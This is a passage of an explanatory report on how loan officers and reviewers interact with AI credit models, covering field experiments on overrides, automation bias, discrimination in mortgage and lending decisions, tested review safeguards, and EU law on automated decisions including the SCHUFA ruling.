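| Lender's local staff work in a remote area | 13% | −0.56 | −0.41 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41% | −0.64 | −0.41 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.44 | −0.57 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −0.24 | Unclear |
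| Officer approved the loan around a holiday | 5% | −0.34 | Unclear |

The first five rows list signs of soft information. One officer noted that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Another learned that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. An officer with this kind of knowledge can tell a temporary problem from a lasting one.

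The gains from soft information mostly shrink or disappear in the last column, so much of the benefit seems to come from officers lending more to people they trusted. Whether the lender gained depends on whether those customers would otherwise have borrowed less. The comments may also exaggerate the officers' reasoning, since an officer who has already decided to approve a loan still has to write a justification.

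The harm from personal ties is clearer. This result is more convincing than most of the others because officers are assigned at random, so chance largely decides whether a borrower gets one from the same province. But the researchers did not compare only borrowers from the same province, so regional differences could explain part of the effect. They suggest that officers were too lenient, for example by charging borrowers from their own province less interest.

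Weak supervision may explain the result for remote areas. Officers are supposed to visit the local staff who prepare applications, and they probably go less often to places that are hard to reach. The lender also shows every officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room. Officers who had approved fewer loans than was typical at that time of day in the previous week then made worse decisions, perhaps because they were trying to catch up.

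The evidence that tiredness reduces officers' contribution is weaker. Officers contributed less between 10 and 11 in the morning, between 4 and 5 in the afternoon, and around public holidays, but these effects are small and disappear in the last column of the table. Applicants at busy times may also differ from those at other times.

### Was it algorithm aversion?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgement. In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. One officer at the Chinese lender told researchers that, after more than ten years in the job, officers had "better judgement than the model".

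Chen and colleagues use two signs of aversion to the AI. The first is that an officer keeps changing its recommendations when the borrower has loans from other lenders. Those loans make the case complicated, and the AI should be better at complicated cases, so the officer may be trusting it too little. The second is that the officer asks for documents, such as bank statements, that the AI has already processed.

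Neither is a very good sign of aversion to the AI. Whether a borrower has other loans doesn't directly measure the officer's attitude to the AI. The officer may accept that the AI is good and still misjudge how the debts fit together, as the car lender's underwriters seem to have done with complex loans. An officer who asks for a bank statement may suspect a forgery rather than distrust the AI. A direct test would be to show officers the same recommendation with different labels, for instance as the work of a model or of a senior colleague, and see whether they followed it equally often.

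### Paying officers for loans that go well

Until July 2024, the Chinese lender paid its officers a salary and a bonus that did not explicitly depend on the quality of their loans. From 1 July it gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. The table compares some of the effects before and after the change, in percentage points of the amount lent. Each circumstance is estimated separately, so the estimates differ a little from those above.

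| Circumstance | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|
| Comment covers the business's prospects | +0.02 | +0.47 |
| Comment mentions family support | +0.20 | +0.79 |
| Same home province | −1.57 | −0.31 |
| Lender's local staff in a remote area | −0.88 | −0.20 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Borrower has other loans | −1.32 | −1.72 |
| Peak hour | 0.00 | −0.60 |

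Once officers had a financial interest in how loans turned out, they apparently made better use of soft information and favoured people from their home area less. Pressure from colleagues' progress did more harm than before, which is plausible because half of the officers' evaluation still depended on the number of approvals. Chen and colleagues think officers also became more reluctant to rely on the AI and more tired, because they had more to lose from each decision.

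The pay change applied to every officer on the same day, so nobody knows what they would have done without it. Around that time the lender also separated the officers' department from the one that finds new customers, whose main target was loan volume, and this could also have reduced favouritism. The researchers dropped loans with money still outstanding that was not yet due, which probably removed more of the later loans. The sample has 11,375 loans from the first half of the year and 7,115 from the second, and the second half probably has a larger share of customers who borrowed for short periods.

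### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

In another field experiment, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) asked evaluators to judge loan applications alongside an algorithm. Evaluators had either a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and saw either the algorithm's recommendation alone or its reasons as well. They first decided alone, then saw the recommendation and made a final decision, according to co-author Tian Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*. This makes it possible to compare the person, the algorithm and the two together on the same application.

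Evaluators who used the algorithm made better final decisions than either evaluators or the algorithm alone. Seeing the algorithm's reasons increased this benefit when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant, but reduced it when they had little. An evaluator who knows only a few facts has nothing to check the reasons against and may simply find them persuasive.

The algorithm's reasons were most useful when they seemed to contradict its recommendation. For example, an evaluator has grounds to look again if the algorithm recommends rejecting an applicant but lists a steady income and a clean repayment record among the facts that mattered most. Wang and colleagues found that such contradictions made evaluators more likely to disagree with the algorithm, and more likely to be right when they did. But when evaluators disagreed because they generally judged applicants differently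 from the algorithm, decisions did not improve.

In an interview for Arizona State University's news article *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu said the algorithm was already highly accurate and the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators mainly reduced wrongful rejections, without significantly increasing the number of approved borrowers who defaulted. The article's introduction credits the improvement to encouraging officers to evaluate the AI critically, but the experiment varied the information and reasons they saw, not how much encouragement they got.

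To count wrongful rejections, researchers have to know which rejected applicants would have repaid. A lender can't repeat that measurement on its own files because it observes repayment only for applicants it approved, a problem known as selective labels. It could give officers old applications with known outcomes, but those would all come from people it had already approved.

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a related experiment at a large Asian company that makes very small loans. Evaluators did not improve on the machine's decisions when they had only extensive information or only the machine's explanations. When they had both, the default rate was significantly lower than with the machine alone. The explanations seem to have prompted them to reconsider facts they had overlooked. This benefit may not extend to other kinds of work, since the fraud analysts described earlier became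 more confident when they saw explanations but did not decide significantly better.

Soft information can also lose its value if applicants use AI. In an experiment summarised on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications, and the researchers varied the share that applicants had written with a language model. When the share was between 15% and 30%, evaluators approved more good borrowers and defaults did not rise. When it was between 60% and 75%, the applications sounded so alike that evaluators put in less effort and became more cautious, but did not choose borrowers any better. It is harder for applicants to use AI this way in a telephone call like the electrician's, unless the AI does the talking.

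### When the pandemic broke the old patterns

A model learns from past loans, so a sudden change can cause errors that a person might notice sooner. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) tests this idea using US new-car loans made between 2018 and 2022.

Because no lender randomly assigned these loans to automatic or human decisions, Khoei used credit score thresholds above which Nissan Finance and Volkswagen Financial Services automated many more decisions. At Nissan, the share of automatic decisions jumped by 16 percentage points at a score of 720. An applicant who scores 722 is much like one who scores 718, so if loans just above the threshold start to do worse than loans just below it, automation may be the reason.

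Before the pandemic, Khoei found no clear difference between automated and human decisions. This fits the car lender's randomized experiment, because Khoei's thresholds were at fairly high scores and the car lender's software had little advantage with safe borrowers. Among loans made after the pandemic began, Khoei estimates that those approved automatically were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within one year, 9.1 points within two and 14.3 points within three.

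These effects are suspiciously large, since only 2.7% of all the loans near the thresholds defaulted within three years. They come from a division. After the pandemic began, passing a threshold raised the chance of an automatic decision by only about 5.6 points. To produce an estimate of 14.3 points, it must have raised the default rate by about 0.8 points:

```
0.8 points more defaults / 0.056 more automatic decisions  =  14.3 points
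```

The method attributes the whole 0.8 points to the one loan in eighteen whose handling changed at the threshold, so it multiplies the 0.8 points by eighteen. If anything else made borrowers just above the threshold slightly riskier during the pandemic, the method multiplies that error by eighteen too. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size.

Khoei's other comparison covers many more lenders. After the pandemic began, the three-year default rate on new loans rose by 2.6 percentage points more at fully automated lenders than at lenders that used both software and people. This effect is substantial but plausible, given the sample's average default rate of 4.7%. It was strongest among borrowers with low credit scores. However, fully automated lenders may differ from the others in ways that mattered during the pandemic, such as the brands they finance.

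The likely explanation is that underwriters became more careful while the software kept working as before. Near the thresholds, automated loans became larger and had longer terms relative to those made by people. Khoei argues that underwriters knew government help had temporarily raised credit scores and could foresee which industries would lay off staff, though the data don't show what the underwriters were thinking. Automated loans also became relatively more expensive, which may itself have caused some of the defaults.

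Selective labels matter here because the data contain only loans that lenders made and then packaged into securities for investors. If underwriters avoided defaults by turning away many people who would have repaid, their default rate would look good but the lender might have lost money.

Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, also found that an old pattern broke. Unemployment had a weaker effect on car-loan defaults in both the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. A model fitted to earlier years would tend to predict too many defaults when unemployment rose, making a lender too cautious. The software in Khoei's study seems to have been too generous, so a bank that knows its model has become unreliable still doesn't know whether it is too cautious or too generous.

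Staff can also respond without reading any applications. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) examined online small-business lenders in March 2020. According to Khoei's summary, these lenders reduced or stopped lending because their models had become unreliable. This limits losses but also cuts off good customers. A lender with experienced underwriters could have continued to serve some of those customers.

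It is hard to hire those underwriters once a crisis has begun. Lenders that already used both methods moved only 2.6% of their decisions from software to people during the pandemic, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff. The gap in defaults later narrowed, probably because lenders updated their models with new data.

Whether underwriters are worth keeping for crises depends on how often crises happen. Suppose software earns £100 more per loan than underwriters do in normal times and £600 less in a crisis. Software is then the better choice unless more than one loan in seven is made during a crisis. A bank could also let software make most decisions but send underwriters enough applications to keep them in practice.

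### Why the results differ

The results of the car-loan and slider experiments seem to conflict on difficult cases. Underwriters did worst on complex car loans, while suppliers did best with the firms about which least was known. The suppliers probably had more information that the model lacked. Car lenders usually receive applications through a dealer, so their underwriters see much the same file as the software does, whereas a supplier may have dealt with a customer for years. A case can be difficult because there are too many facts to combine, which favours the model, or because the important facts are not on record, which favours a person who can find them.

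The Chinese lender's officers seem to improve on the model's decisions when they learn why a borrower's debts have risen, and to worsen them when a borrower has several other loans. This agrees with the car-loan results, though the evidence on soft information is weaker than the evidence on debts.

Lu says that the gains came from a few well-chosen corrections. This does not necessarily conflict with the evidence from the Chinese lender, where 61% of approved loans were low-side overrides (loans the AI had recommended rejecting). We can infer little from that percentage about how often officers disagreed with the AI, because it leaves out the applications they rejected. Suppose the AI recommends approving 39 out of 1,000 applications, and officers approve all of those plus 61 of the other 961. Then 61% of the approved loans are overrides, although officers overturned only about 6% of the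 AI's rejections. Calculating how often officers actually overturned the AI's rejections would require records of the rejected applications.

A person can also be useful without improving the decision. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested investment advice at a large European savings bank. Giving a banker the final say over the AI's advice did not lower its quality, and customers were more likely to follow the advice, which left them better off. This matters less in lending, where few applicants need persuading to take a loan.

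A bank can test its officers by randomly sending some applications to the model alone and others to an officer who sees the model's result, then comparing the average profit per application after review costs. Small gains are hard to detect this way. In the referral-band example, officers who reviewed applicants like B earned the bank an average of £4 per review after costs. But results vary by almost £600 from one application to the next, because most earn nothing and one in a hundred loses £5,400. The bank would need about 88,000 reviews to reduce the typical chance error to £2, half the average gain. If the average gain were £40, about 900 reviews would reduce the error to half the gain.

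## Does human review catch errors and discrimination?

An officer who raises a bank's average profit can still miss the model's rare but serious errors, or treat some groups of applicants worse than others. Banks and lawmakers often rely on human review to prevent both problems, but reviewers can also add their own mistakes and biases.

### One error in a hundred files

If a system makes the right decision 99% of the time, a reviewer who checks 100 of its decisions a day will come across about one error a day, and none on more than a third of days. At four minutes a file, the checks take her nearly seven hours a day. An error here means something a careful reader could find in the file, such as a payslip with someone else's name on it. A sound loan that later defaults doesn't count.

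If a model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who confirms every decision unread will be too. The bank is unlikely to notice the errors soon, because bad loans take months to default and wrongly declined applicants usually go elsewhere. After a few weeks of correct results, skimming may seem reasonable to the reviewer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can develop this way even in conscientious staff.

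Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for people who are trying. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading loan files is a different task, but the reviewer is also looking for something that appears in only one file in a hundred.

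A reviewer can also do harm by changing correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 10,000 files. If a reviewer corrects 70 of them but wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 new errors, and the total rises to 129. If all errors count equally, she improves on the system only when she overturns less than about 0.7% of its correct decisions. For a system that is right 99.9% of the time, that limit falls to about 0.07%, assuming she still corrects 70% of the errors. A good reviewer of a very accurate model therefore agrees with it almost always, so a high agreement rate doesn't show whether a reviewer is actually reading the files.

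In June, Crosman (2026) reported in *Another potential AI problem* that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored staff miss the mistakes of AI models that are usually right.

Reviewers may not learn with practice to reject an algorithm's bad advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked. But the same article mentions child welfare experts in the UK who did correct an algorithm's bad advice.

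There is less direct evidence from lending. The loan evaluators and fraud analysts described earlier did not always decide better when they saw a model's reasons, perhaps because they sometimes accepted those reasons too easily. But in a large experiment that included bankers, people followed the AI too little.

### Bankers with a fair AI and a discriminatory one

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested human oversight on 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

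First, 528 members of the public played the applicants. For the hiring task, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, each received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. On average, they repaid 108 points.

The researchers trained two kinds of model on this data. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality. This is a narrow kind of fairness, because income and education can also differ between groups. The researchers chose it after more elaborate methods failed to protect both characteristics at once.

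Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third did this without AI. The rest saw an AI's grades, with plus and minus signs beside each characteristic. Users of the generic AI could therefore see that being male raised an applicant's grade. The researchers also told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

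People followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but followed neither very much. Even when the AI's grades for two applicants were furthest apart, people chose the better-graded one only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' choices: points repaid on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
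| If they had followed the AI | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Recruiters' choices: sums solved | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If they had followed the AI | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the participants did no better than chance. Bankers who followed the generic AI would have earned about 10 more points per loan, though the true advantage may be smaller because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants.

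The professionals also failed to filter out the generic AI's discrimination. Without AI, the bankers showed no bias by gender or nationality, though participants as a whole favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, male participants went from favouring women to favouring men. Italian participants, who had shown no nationality bias without AI, became less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but left German participants' bias against Italians unchanged.

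Advice can have this effect even if people mostly ignore it, because small shifts in the same direction add up. If an AI recommends the man in each of 1,000 pairs of a man and a woman, and this raises the share of men chosen by five percentage points, 50 fewer women are chosen.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the participants' behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But automation bias had little chance to develop, because participants made only 12 choices and never learned whether the AI had been right. The reviewer with 100 files a day sees the AI get cases right for weeks.

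The conference paper also concludes that people overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. But in its results, participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with an AI as without one, so the fair AI apparently neither strengthened nor corrected these preferences.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what a good loan officer could do. Participants had no information about the applicants that the generic AI did not also have, and they could not ask questions. They also had no experience of the task, which was to predict how much a stranger would choose to repay in a game.

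Participants were poor judges of their own use of the AI. They rated the two kinds of AI as equally fair, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. Those who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to follow it. A bank therefore can't learn much by asking its reviewers how they use a model.

The 13 participants who were interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They trusted the AI to process data but thought they were better at judging individual circumstances and "soft" qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview. They said they rarely found out whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

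A reviewer who puts the employer's interests first may correct AI decisions that cost the bank money but let through discriminatory ones that don't. A bank that wants reviewers to look for discrimination has to make that part of their job.

### Mortgage decisions by race

Most American mortgage lenders run applications through Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter or a similar system, which is not given the applicant's race, and then an underwriter makes the final decision. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for which they had both the software's recommendation and the lender's decision.

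Lenders turned down 18% of Black applicants, more than twice the rate for White applicants. The table shows how the gap shrinks when the comparison accounts for more of the information the lender had.

| Applicants compared | Black–White gap in denials | Hispanic–White gap |
|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Those with the same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Those who also had similar credit scores, debts, incomes and loans | 2 points | 1 point |

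If lenders had followed the software, the Black–White gap would still have been about 9 points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts on average. Human decisions therefore did not close the overall gap, and they left a difference of one or two points between applicants whose applications looked the same. This difference was 1.4 points for Asian applicants.

The remaining difference appeared in both kinds of override. Lenders were more likely to reject minority applicants the software had approved, and to approve White applicants it had not. They rejected about 20 more out of every 1,000 Black applicants than out of every 1,000 similar White applicants.

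This may not all be discrimination, because underwriters also see facts that are missing from the data, such as how much cash an applicant has in reserve. The software also receives some of these facts, and it was 1.5 points less likely to approve Black applicants than White applicants who looked the same in the data. Since it can't take race into account, the additional facts it receives must have been worse on average for Black applicants. But the software showed almost no such difference for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation is weaker for them.

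Bhutta and colleagues also compared the 100 largest lenders. Those that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained racial gaps, while the least strict had almost none. Strict lenders could be holding all applicants to higher standards on factors missing from the data, with minority applicants falling short more often. It could also be that lenders that decline hardly anyone have little opportunity to treat groups differently. The strict lenders' loans performed better than their recorded risk would suggest, which favours the first explanation.

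A study by Alicia Munnell and colleagues, which also used detailed controls, found a gap of about 8 points in the early 1990s. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the fall since then mainly to better compliance with fair-lending law. Automated underwriting spread over the same period and may have helped, but comparing two periods can't separate the two causes.

Officers can also affect the outcome before anyone makes a decision, by helping some applicants more than others with their paperwork. Lenders often attributed the unexplained denials to incomplete applications or facts they couldn't verify. Scott Frame and colleagues found in 2022 that minority applicants were more likely to complete an application and get a mortgage when they had a minority loan officer. Shared background can also make officers too lenient, as it seems to have done at the Chinese lender.

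Comparing applicants with the same credit score also assumes that the score is equally reliable for everyone. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) estimate that making scores equally precise for all groups would cut the disparities in US mortgage approval rates by about half, which reviewers could not achieve by treating identical files the same way.

### Who gets sent to a person

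Imprecise scores also affect which applicants a person reviews. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2026, first posted in August 2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues start from the fact that models tend to be less certain about groups with short or patchy credit records. A bank that refers uncertain cases will refer more people from those groups. Those applicants will wait longer for a decision, which will depend more on which officer they get.

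Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from people with long credit records and 1,000 from people with short records. It refers 100 of the applicants with long records to officers, and 250 of those with short records. If biased officers wrongly decline 4% of the referred applicants with short records, ten of them lose a loan. Only four would if the bank referred them at the same rate as applicants with long records.

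Whether referral harms a group also depends on what the bank would have decided without it. In the earlier referral band of 9.3% to 16.7%, the bank would otherwise have approved applicants with PDs below 10% and declined the rest. An officer can therefore only hurt the lower-risk applicants, by declining them, and only help the others, by approving them. A group whose members mostly fall in the upper part of the band could gain from more human discretion, even if the officers are somewhat biased.

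Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy:

```
Entropy = −PD × log₂(PD) − (1 − PD) × log₂(1 − PD)
```

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the outcome and 1 when the probability of default (PD) is 50%, which makes it a poor guide to which loans to refer. With a threshold of 0.9, the bank would refer applicants with PDs between 32% and 68%, nearly all of whom it should decline, and would miss those near its 10% cut-off, where entropy is only 0.47. Entropy also ignores how much data a PD is based on. The argument about unequal referral still applies to better measures if they also select some groups more often.

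The bank can handle an uncertain prediction by withholding it, so that the officer decides unaided, or by showing it with a warning. Withholding it prevents the officer from relying on a weak estimate, but also removes information that might have improved the decision. It also doesn't stop the officer from confirming high-confidence predictions without thinking.

A warning keeps the information and puts every applicant through the same process. But people often struggle to interpret uncertainty, and an officer may treat the warning as a mark against the applicant. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that an officer will see the warning and decline an applicant whom the model rates as probably safe. If officers do this more often to some groups, the warning harms the people it was meant to protect. Officers may also start to ignore warnings that appear too often.

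The Wisconsin Supreme Court took a similar approach in 2016, when it allowed judges to see a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime, but only with five written warnings about the tool's limits. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and have already seen the score.

They still prefer a warning, mostly for legal reasons, because it is a less drastic way to pursue the same aim. They ran no experiment and accept that nobody can be sure it leads to better decisions. A bank could test this by randomly withholding some uncertain predictions, showing others with a warning, and comparing approvals and defaults for each group. A specific warning would probably also work better than a yellow flag because it can include what the officer should do, as in "We have few records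 of similar businesses, so ask for recent accounts."

### Model, rule and override in one case

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's settlement text, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains allegations about all three parts of Earnest's lending process. Earnest denies the allegations and settled before any trial.

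| Part | What the state alleged | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Earnest automatically declined applicants without at least a green card, before considering whether they could repay | June 2023 |
| Model | The model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones | September 2017 |
| Staff | Underwriters changed decisions and interest rates without the senior approval that Earnest's own policy required | 2018 |

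The model used college default rates, so two graduates with the same salary and credit record could get different terms because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. Staff could widen or narrow these differences. For example, an underwriter could offer someone at a top law firm a better rate than the score justified.

Earnest gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them, and it did not routinely record why staff departed from the model. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, some applicants with similar finances got different results, and staff discussed individual underwriters' biases in internal messages.

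The state alleged that Earnest designed its later model for new student loans, a product it launched in 2019, at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. A model designed this way can preserve underwriters' preferences even after the lender removes them from the process. Comparing the model with past human decisions also becomes a weaker check, because close agreement may only mean that the model reproduces the faults in those decisions.

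The state also alleged that staff sometimes could not give rejected applicants the true reason. They had to choose from a menu that lacked some of the model's factors, and when the software produced no reason, an employee had to work one out without knowing why the model had declined the applicant. An employee who doesn't know the model's reasons can't check its decision either.

The settlement gives no figures for how many people each part affected, so it doesn't show which did the most harm. Much of the alleged conduct was also years old. Still, the case shows why a bank should test the parts together, since a fair model would not have helped someone the immigration rule had already excluded.

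### Which safeguards have been tested?

A bank can ask reviewers to **record their own judgement before they see the score**. In a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested alternatives to showing people an AI's answer and explanation straight away, including one in which people decided before they saw the AI's suggestion. Overall, people were less likely to accept wrong suggestions with these alternatives. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

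The loan evaluators in the experiment by Wang and colleagues also decided alone first, but all of them worked in that order, so their good results don't show that the order helped. Recording a judgement first also lets the bank count how often the score changes people's minds and check whether the change was right. However, it saves no reading time and can't remove a bias the reviewer already has.

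**Planted test cases** address the problem of rare errors more directly. In a 2007 study by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they got feedback on their answers. This study also used images rather than loan files.

If the bank adds two altered files a day to the reviewer's 100, about one file in 34 contains an error instead of one in 100. If she finds 30 of the 40 errors planted over 20 working days, the bank can estimate that she catches about 75% of errors, though chance typically shifts such an estimate by about seven percentage points. The bank can't calculate this rate from real errors because it doesn't know how many she missed. The planted files must look genuine, and the bank must make sure that none of them leads to a payment.

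A bank can test for discrimination in a similar way by giving different reviewers the same file with only the applicant's name or nationality changed. Researchers have long used matched applications like these to study discrimination in hiring.

In a **blind second review**, another person judges the file without seeing the score or the first reviewer's decision. This makes the second reviewer less likely to simply agree. None of the lending experiments described so far compared blind review with ordinary review. Blind review is an inefficient way to look for rare errors. If the bank sends a random 5% of the reviewer's 2,000 monthly files to a colleague, those 100 files will contain about one error by the system. Blind review is better for checking whether two officers would treat the same applicant alike, which is useful mainly in the referral band.

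The evidence from lending about **workload limits** is indirect, though the idea is intuitively appealing. The study of the Chinese lender found only weak signs of tiredness and did not test a lighter workload. Halving the reviewer's files to 50 a day would give her eight minutes for each, but 99 in 100 files would still be correct.

It may be better to give a reviewer fewer files, chosen so that a larger share of them contain errors. Suppose a bank's 10,000 files contain 100 errors, and the bank can pick out 2,000 files that contain 60 of them. If the reviewer catches 80% of those 60, she finds 48. If she read all 10,000 files and caught half the errors, she would find 50, but she would have to read five times as many files. With the smaller set, nobody reviews the other 8,000 files, so the bank should still check a random sample of them.

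Finally, banks can **audit overrides by group**. The Earnest settlement requires the company to check every year that its underwriters' decisions comply with fair-lending law, and to keep records of those decisions for at least four years. The mortgage study shows that this kind of analysis can detect small gaps, but it used millions of applications. A bank needs about 2,000 otherwise similar applicants in each group to distinguish a gap between denial rates of 10% and 12% from chance. That is possible for a large lender but not for a single branch or officer.

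Average default rates can also mislead auditors who are checking whether officers hold two groups to different standards. If officers are stricter with one group, its borrowers who only just got a loan should default less often than the other group's. But averages across all approved borrowers can differ even when the standard is the same. Suppose officers approve everyone with a PD below 15%. If one group's approved borrowers mostly have PDs near 14% and the other's mostly near 8%, the first group will have a higher default rate. Auditors should compare borrowers close to the limit and read the files where officers departed from the model's result.

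## What does the law require of the person in the decision?

Banks can decide how to test and supervise reviewers, but the law gives many declined applicants a right to an explanation, to review by a person, or to both. Suppose Marta applies online for €12,000 to replace her kitchen. The model puts her probability of default at 18%, above her bank's 16.7% cutoff, so the software recommends a refusal. An employee opens her file for 30 seconds and clicks "confirm". He has the authority to approve the loan, but he has changed only two of the last 500 refusals the software recommended to him.

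In the EU and Britain, the bank's legal duties to Marta depend partly on whether those 30 seconds count as a human decision, but in the United States this makes almost no difference.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A French law of 1978 already barred court decisions that assessed someone's behaviour by automated processing alone, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026).

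Article 22 still lets a bank automate a loan decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the customer, or if the customer explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the customer give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

Under guidelines the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017, a bank cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by putting an employee at the end of the process and saying that a person decided. The human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review". The guidelines do not cover cases where one company calculates the score and another issues the refusal.

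The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA case, on 7 December 2023. The case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the German credit bureau Schufa. She asked Schufa what information it held on her. Schufa told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

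Article 22 applies when three conditions are met. First, there must be a decision, and the Court held that this includes a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must be solely automated, as Schufa's calculation was. Third, it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The Court held that it did, relying on the German court's finding that banks refuse the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. Producing a score is therefore already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

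The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. Schufa would not have to explain its score to the applicant, because it would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain the score, because it generally doesn't know how Schufa calculated it.

The Court left the German court to decide whether a German law on scoring authorises credit scores, rather than banning them itself. However, the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if no customer complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission later tried to change this reading.

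### An employee who nearly always follows the score

Under the Court's reasoning, a bank employee's signature on a refusal does little to make the decision a human one, because the score itself counts as the decision and software produces it before the employee is involved. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* draws the same conclusion about banks whose staff follow Schufa's scores in almost all cases.

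According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, a blog about constitutional law, the result depends on a factual finding about how banks use the score. The same score could therefore be an automated decision when one bank uses it and only information when another does. A credit bureau would have to know how its customers use its scores to know its own legal duties.

The Court gave no percentage for "almost all cases", and a bank checking itself against the phrase could easily measure how often staff agree with the score overall instead of how often an insufficient score leads to refusal. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have insufficient scores, and staff refuse 120 of them and approve everyone else. Their decisions match the score in 920 of 1,000 cases, or 92%, which looks like rubber-stamping. But an insufficient score led to refusal only 60% of the time, which is far from almost always.

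Even a refusal rate of 95% among those 200 people wouldn't prove that the score caused the refusals. Applicants with low scores often have missed payments and low incomes too, and an officer who never saw the score might refuse most of them. The bank could test this by giving officers old files with the score changed. If they refuse 95 out of 100 files with the true score and 90 when the same files show a good score, they are mostly judging the rest of the file. If refusals fall to 20, they are mostly relying on the score. The judgment doesn't require such a test, but it would provide much better evidence than an agreement rate.

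Unlike in SCHUFA, Marta's bank calculated her PD itself. The bank knows its own model, so she can ask the bank about it, which weakens the Court's argument about a gap in protection. It is therefore less certain that an internal PD counts as a separate decision. This may not matter to Marta, because if the employee's click was only a formality, the refusal itself was solely automated.

In the German lending process described earlier, front-desk staff have almost no discretion over a red-light refusal, so their involvement can hardly be meaningful, however long they spend on the file. A risk analyst's refusal of a yellow case is much more likely to count as a human decision. But if the analysts refuse nearly everyone with a poor Schufa score, the reasoning in SCHUFA still applies to that score.

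### What the customer can have explained

People affected by solely automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) settled what this phrase means. In that case, a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then failed to explain the assessment properly.

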